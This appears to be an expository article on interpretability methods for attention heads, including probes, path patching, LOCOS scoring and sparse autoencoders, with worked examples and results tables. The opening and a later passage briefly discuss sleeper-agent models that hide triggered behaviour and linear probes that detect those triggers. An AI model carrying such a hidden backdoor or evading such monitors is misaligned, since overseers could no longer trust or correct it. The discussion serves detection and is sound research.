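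The best case for per-head probes is as a way to find what information is present, whether or not the model uses it. A probe makes no assumption about the form in which later layers use a write, so it may find an intermediate variable, such as the position of an object, in a head whose decoded tokens look like noise. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for generating hypotheses to test causally, and for auditing, where it matters whether information is present. They describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector on the residual stream ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a detector is useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the detected direction. However, a head's place in a circuit depends on which later components use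 its write, and finding those components requires changing their connections to the head.

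## Finding circuits with each method

Researchers found the best-known circuit in a language model by decoding single heads and running experiments on the connections between them. Decoding identified the heads that write the answer, and the experiments identified the other heads that determine what that answer is. Several recent studies have used both methods on other models, and the two methods have not always agreed.

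### Working back from the answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object of a sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model has to find both names, detect that one occurs twice, and output the other.

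Wang and colleagues started from the output, measuring each head's direct effect on the difference between the logits of the two names. A few late heads stood out. At the last position, they attended mainly to "Mary" and raised its logit, so the researchers called them name-mover heads.

A head could raise the logit for "Mary" because of something peculiar to these prompts. If it copies names in general, its weights should turn the vector for any name into a write that promotes the same name. The researchers tested this without using the head's attention weights. They took the residual-stream vector $x$ at a name's position early in the model and computed

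$$x\,W_V W_O^h\, W_U,$$

which gives the logits the head would contribute if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name they had put in was among the highest-scoring tokens. (MAPS later applied the same product to the whole table of token embeddings.)

This shows how "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Some earlier component must influence their queries, and it need not write anything that resembles either name. Wang and colleagues looked for such components with path patching, which measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver):

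1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt, while holding all the other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that now reaches the receiver, which here is the name movers' queries.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond.

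The change in the final logits comes only from the path between the sender and the receiver. Ordinary patching of the sender would mix this path's effect with those of the sender's other paths.

A small calculation shows why direct readings miss the senders. Suppose a name mover adds 4 logits to the margin for "Mary" when all its attention is on "Mary", and subtracts 4 when all its attention is on "John". With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it adds $4 \times 0.9 - 4 \times 0.1 = 3.2$. If replacing a sender's output makes both weights 0.5, the name mover adds nothing, so the sender is responsible for 3.2 logits. But if the sender's output is perpendicular to the unembedding columns of both names, direct logit attribution would give it a score of zero, and the logit lens would return unrelated tokens.

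The senders were a group that Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the name that occurs twice. Their output makes the name movers attend less to that name. They help move information from the second mention of the name to the last position, a step that Nanda's patching experiment located in layers 7 and 8. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the S-inhibition heads as receivers, they found earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

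A probe on an S-inhibition head might show that the head carries information about the repeated name, but not that this information acts through the queries of the name mover heads.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some are backups, which take over part of the name movers' work after ablation, an early example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by three criteria:

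- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: it leaves out nothing important that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: it contains nothing unnecessary.

They report that the results support their explanation but also point to remaining gaps. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later traced parts of the same circuit through the signals that heads send one another, and showed redundant paths in more detail than previous studies had.

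### Scoring a write by its source

A name mover copies the word it attends to, which makes it fairly easy to recognise. Many questions about long texts have no word to copy in this way. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a passage that connects a character, Yuki, with the Eiffel Tower. When the answer is "Yuki", the head that supplies it may be attending to "Eiffel Tower". An older method would miss this head because it looks for heads whose most-attended token is the one the model outputs.

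Their method, LOCOS, scores the write instead. The contribution from source position $s$ to the logit of the correct token $y$ at answer step $t$ is

$$\phi_{t,s} = a_{t,s}\,\big(v_s W_O^h\big)\cdot u_y .$$

This is direct logit attribution for one position. LOCOS then compares the relevant passage $N$, which has $n$ tokens, with the rest of a context of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{score}_h = \text{mean over } t \text{ of } \left[\;\sum_{s \in N} \phi_{t,s} \;-\; \frac{n}{T-n}\sum_{s \notin N} \phi_{t,s}\right].$$

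The fraction rescales the second sum to a region the length of the passage. For a 10-token passage in a context of 1,010 tokens, a head that contributes 1.3 logits from the passage and 2 from everywhere else has a score of $1.3 - 0.01 \times 2 = 1.28$. A head that contributes 0.01 logits from every position adds 10.1 in total, but its score is $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. Ordinary direct logit attribution would rank the second head far above the first, although that head does not retrieve anything from the passage.

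Gema and colleagues tested the selected heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about a fact hidden in a long text, and the questions are worded differently from the fact. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation.

| How the heads were chosen | Score after ablating 5 heads | Score after ablating 50 heads |
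|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attended token matches output, on literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Attended token matches output, on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought it close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. The models' accuracy on arithmetic and on facts learned in training stayed near its original level, so general damage to the models does not explain the drop.

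The ablation replaces a head's query with its average and leaves the rest of the head intact. The head still produces an output, but what it attends to no longer depends on the question. This also makes it possible to ablate single heads in models with grouped-query attention.

The LOCOS score differs from the older one in two ways: it uses the write, and it compares the passage with the rest of the context. To separate these effects, Gema and colleagues kept the comparison but replaced $\phi$ with the attention weight alone. Ablating the 50 heads this version selected reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, so much of LOCOS's advantage over the older method came from the comparison between positions. Ablating the heads selected by the full score did more damage than the attention-only version in three models and about the same in two. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was more effective,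 and ablating 20 heads reduced the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the write mainly makes the selection more reliable across models.

The test may be circular, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so disrupting them should lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the passage. Performance barely changed. However, a head can also score negative because it lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the passage, and disrupting such a head should help the model. The control would be more convincing if it included only heads with a large positive contribution from outside the passage.

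The group result is also weak evidence about individual heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, the top ten shared only two heads with LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore advise treating the LOCOS heads as a set that matters collectively. The set's advantage also depends on the task. Ablating the set lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1, ablating heads chosen by attention lowered accuracy on that benchmark more.

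### Choosing heads by a list of words

LOCOS needs a correct token for each prompt. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a concept, such as colours or numbers, and looks for heads whose outputs align with the unembedding directions of words for it. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on the study, identifies the underlying algorithm as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit.

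The algorithm works on many outputs of a head at once. It finds the word direction that best fits all of them together, removes what that direction explains, and repeats the search on the remainder. If $P$ holds the head's writes, one per row, and $R$ is what remains after a few words, then

$$1 - \frac{\|R\|^2}{\|P\|^2}$$

is the share of the writes that those words explain.

In the earlier two-head example, head A wrote $(2,1,0,3)$ for three dots and $(1,2,0,3)$ for seven. The directions for "three" and "seven" are the first two coordinates, which account for 10 of the total squared length of 28, or 36%. If we first subtract head A's average write, the remainders are $(0.5,-0.5,0,0)$ and $(-0.5,0.5,0,0)$, and the two directions account for 100%. For head B the share is zero either way. Subtracting the average also prevents the opposite error, in which a head that writes "three" on every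 image looks like a perfect number head.

Pooling many inputs guards against reading too much into one prompt. Basile and colleagues found that editing about 1% of the heads, selected in this way, was enough to suppress or strengthen a concept in the model's output. This is useful for steering, but Wang and Veitch's results with random heads suggest that a successful edit doesn't prove where a concept is located. Like other direct readings, the method misses heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer by changing other heads' attention.

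### Testing a reading by ablation

A direct reading is most useful when it predicts the result of an intervention. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. The model completes 97.5% of test grids correctly. Its vocabulary has a separate token for each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit, so the unembedding can show exactly which moves a head promotes or suppresses.

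Some heads in the middle layers attended mostly to one part of the board, such as a box or a group of three columns. Direct logit attribution suggested that these heads enforce the rules of the game. For example, the head responsible for a column lowered the logit for placing a 4 there if the column already contained one, and raised it if the 4 was missing.

If this reading is correct, removing the head should make illegal moves in its own region more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced three heads' outputs with their averages and measured how the logits of illegal moves changed in each head's region and in a region of the same type elsewhere on the board.

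| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

For L4H6, the increase multiplies the odds of an illegal move by about 4, relative to any move whose logit stays the same. The effect has the predicted sign and location, which would be unlikely if the decoded logits were an artefact. The control rules out a general rise in illegal moves, since the same ablation slightly lowered them elsewhere. The control does not compare L4H6 with other heads, so the table cannot show whether another head enforces the rules for columns 4–6 as well.

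Sudoku is also well suited to decoding through the unembedding because the vocabulary has a token for everything the heads must represent about a move, whereas a vision-language model has no token for "there is a dot in this patch".

### Equal direct effects, unequal results

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied how models choose among equally valid numbers and found that later layers treated two similar writes very differently. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. On one prompt the model answered 17, but changing a single MLP neuron in layer 29 just before the answer made it say 15. The first digit was the same, and the researchers had removed the edit by the time the model processed that digit. The edit must therefore have affected the second digit through stored keys and values, which attention heads in later layers could access.

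Huang and Liu ranked the 32 heads in layer 33 by a projection score computed from saved activations, and head 26 came first. To test this head, they replaced its activation in the edited run with its value from a run where part of the edit's trace had been undone, then measured the change in the log-odds of "7" against "5" as the second digit. For comparison, they did the same with the other 31 heads together.

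| Measure | Head 26 | Other 31 heads together |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the attention output | 1.739 | 1.733 |
| Direct effect on the log-odds | +0.022 | +0.023 |
| Total effect on the log-odds | +0.153 | +0.034 |
| Total effect with the last two MLPs held fixed | +0.033 | +0.031 |

Measured by direct effects alone, head 26 appears to matter about as much as the other heads combined, but its total effect was about 4.5 times as large. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run, the difference almost disappeared, so most of it depended on how those MLPs responded. The final normalisation accounted for almost none of it.

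Either replacement brought the answer back to 17, because the edited run favoured "5" over "7" by only 0.03. A test that recorded only the final answer would have missed the difference between the two replacements, so the change in log-odds is a better measure for comparing heads.

The result is best read as showing that this can happen. Huang and Liu chose the prompt because the answer switched, and its margin between 17 and 15 was unusually small, at 0.39 compared with a median of about 19.8 across 18 prompts. On a second prompt, replacing head 26's activation moved the log-odds by 0.10, but the margin was above 10 and the answer never changed. Only one of twelve new wordings met their conditions for the test, and in that one the MLPs again accounted for most of the difference between head 26 and the rest.

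### A procedure

Each kind of evidence can reveal errors that the others miss. The steps below are in a reasonable order for a task such as counting.

1. Score every head's write toward the answer, using the unembedding with a frozen scale. If the relevant part of the input is known, separate the contributions by source position. This catches heads that attend to the right place but write something irrelevant, and heads that push towards the same answer wherever they attend.
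2. Patch or ablate every head, including those with low scores, and compare the results with random heads. This catches heads whose writes have little effect because later layers erase them. It also finds important heads whose writes do not resemble the answer, such as L18H10 in the counting circuit. Patching heads in groups as well as singly helps when some of them can replace others.
3. Use path patching on heads that have a large total effect but a small direct one. This identifies the components through which they act, and catches the mistake of treating a head as the source of an answer when it only changes what another head attends to.
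4. Train probes on these intermediate heads to form hypotheses about what they carry, with held-out inputs, a constant baseline and a control task. Then change the activation along the probe's direction and measure the effect on the component that receives it. This catches information that is present but unused.
5. Ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. If performance drops, the circuit is missing something.

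Researchers can use HeadLens for a second reading at the scoring stage, as long as they also decode a vector of zeros. The per-head maps of Attention Lens count as probes, but for intermediate heads it is better to train probes on a specific variable, such as the number of dots or the position of one object, than on the model's answer.

Choosing that variable can be difficult. Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained probes on the residual stream to predict the digit in each Sudoku cell, and accuracy peaked at 80%. They then trained probes to predict whether a given digit was present in a given row, column or box, and accuracy reached 100% in the middle layers. The model organises the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units that matter for the rules, so the first set of probes alone would have wrongly suggested that it represents the board imperfectly.

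The second set also passed a causal test. For a move the model was about to make, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed three components of the residual stream so that the probes would find the digit already present in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the move's logit fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the model changed its first choice in more than 99% of cases. The new choice was still a legal move in 73% of cases. This suggests that the edit changed the model's representation of the board rather than just disrupting the model, though the researchers acknowledge using only one patching protocol.

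These probes' accuracy fell towards zero when they were applied later in a solution, even though the same directions still separated present digits from absent ones perfectly at the middle layers. The probes' thresholds came from the start of the puzzle, when the board is mostly empty, and no longer suited a nearly full one. A drop in probe accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean the information is gone.

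A trained probe can be the right tool by itself when the aim is to detect something rather than explain it, as with the hidden triggers of sleeper agents. The important things to measure are then its error rate, its performance on unfamiliar data and how easily someone could evade it.

### Features spread over several heads

All of these methods analyze heads individually, but a model may split a computation across several heads. On an image with three dots, one head could attend to the left half and write a vector for one dot, while another attends to the right half and writes a vector for two. The vector for "three" would exist only in their sum. Decoding the heads separately would give "one" and "two", and a comparison based on agreement with the model's answer would count both heads as failures.

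Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies them to the concatenated activations of a layer's heads, so one feature can draw on any number of heads. In the indirect-object circuit, features found in work of this kind suggested that the model identifies the right name by tracking whether a name comes before or after the word "and", rather than by tracking the positions of the names, as researchers had thought. An account of a circuit can therefore include the right heads but be wrong about the information they pass on.

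Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared shared and separate dictionaries directly. CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with text, and it can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the picture. To find the heads that read such text, they gave each head its own encoder $E_h$ and trained all the encoders with one decoder $D$:

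$$f = \sigma\big([z_1E_1, \dots, z_HE_H] + b\big), \qquad \hat a = fD + c .$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training brings $\hat a$ close to the layer's real attention output $a = \sum_h p_h$.

This design combines elements of the two methods for decoding heads. Each encoder takes a single head's activation, like the per-head probes in the counting study, but the encoders train together on the heads' combined output, like HeadLens's translators. The training target is the attention block's output, not the model's final answer, so training does not reward a head's encoder for predicting that answer. However, the decoder is not restricted to each head's own slice of the output matrix, so if two heads vary together, a feature of one could help reconstruct the other's output.

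Liu and colleagues then trained an ordinary transcoder of the same size, with a single encoder for all the heads. (A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a later vector instead of its own input.) Its features were spread across many heads. On average, the head that contributed most to a feature supplied only 10–14% of it, compared with 6–8% under an even split. Confining each feature to one head made reconstruction less accurate. The separate encoders still captured most of the attention output, but their error was 17–23% higher, in relative terms, than the single encoder's.

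Separate encoders did better than a single encoder when the researchers picked heads without labelled or edited images. The researchers used a clarity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. Images that share only some printed text tend to look different, so a head whose features have low scores probably responds to text. In the smallest CLIP model, the ranking of heads by this score had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured benefit of suppressing each head when the features came from separate encoders, and 0.49 when they came from the single encoder. In a larger model, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.12. With a different score based on where the text was in the image, the two designs were about equal, and a simple gradient measure that needed no dictionary did slightly better than either.

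Liu and colleagues also tested the selected heads by redirecting their attention away from the image patches. On photographs of objects with misleading notes attached, the average accuracy of five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.0 point. Suppressing a head only when its write was unusually long reduced that loss to about 0.2 points, but lowered accuracy on the misleading photographs to 76.8%. The length of a write doesn't indicate its content, but here it was enough to detect when a text-reading head was active.

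Anthropic's researchers have approached the same problem by starting from features. In an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish much of their interpretability work, they argue that large components such as heads have many unrelated roles across different inputs, so a circuit should use smaller units. In another report there, they describe multitoken transcoders, which predict a layer's attention output for a whole text at once. Each feature has its own set of weights over the heads, so it can combine information that several heads move. This design allows features to be spread across heads but does not show how common such features are. The researchers present it as one of several simple experiments on separate parts of the problem.

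Features can also help explain why a head attends where it does, which decoding its output cannot do. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of features. The idea follows from the formula for attention scores. If the residual stream at position $t$ is a sum of features $f_i$, and the stream at position $s$ is a sum of features $g_j$, then, leaving out biases, positional adjustments and any part the features fail to capture,

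$$q_t \cdot k_s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} g_j^{\top}.$$

Each term is the contribution to the score from one feature at position $t$ paired with one at position $s$. For a name mover, a large negative term might pair a feature for "John has occurred twice" at the last position with a feature for "John" at that name's position. This would describe the S-inhibition heads' effect by the information involved, even if several heads had written that information together.

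Heads remain convenient units because the architecture defines them exactly, while features depend on how the dictionary was trained. Anthropic's researchers still study heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for examining single heads across the full range of a model's data. That range matters for circuit claims because a head that copies names in one set of prompts may do something unrelated in another.
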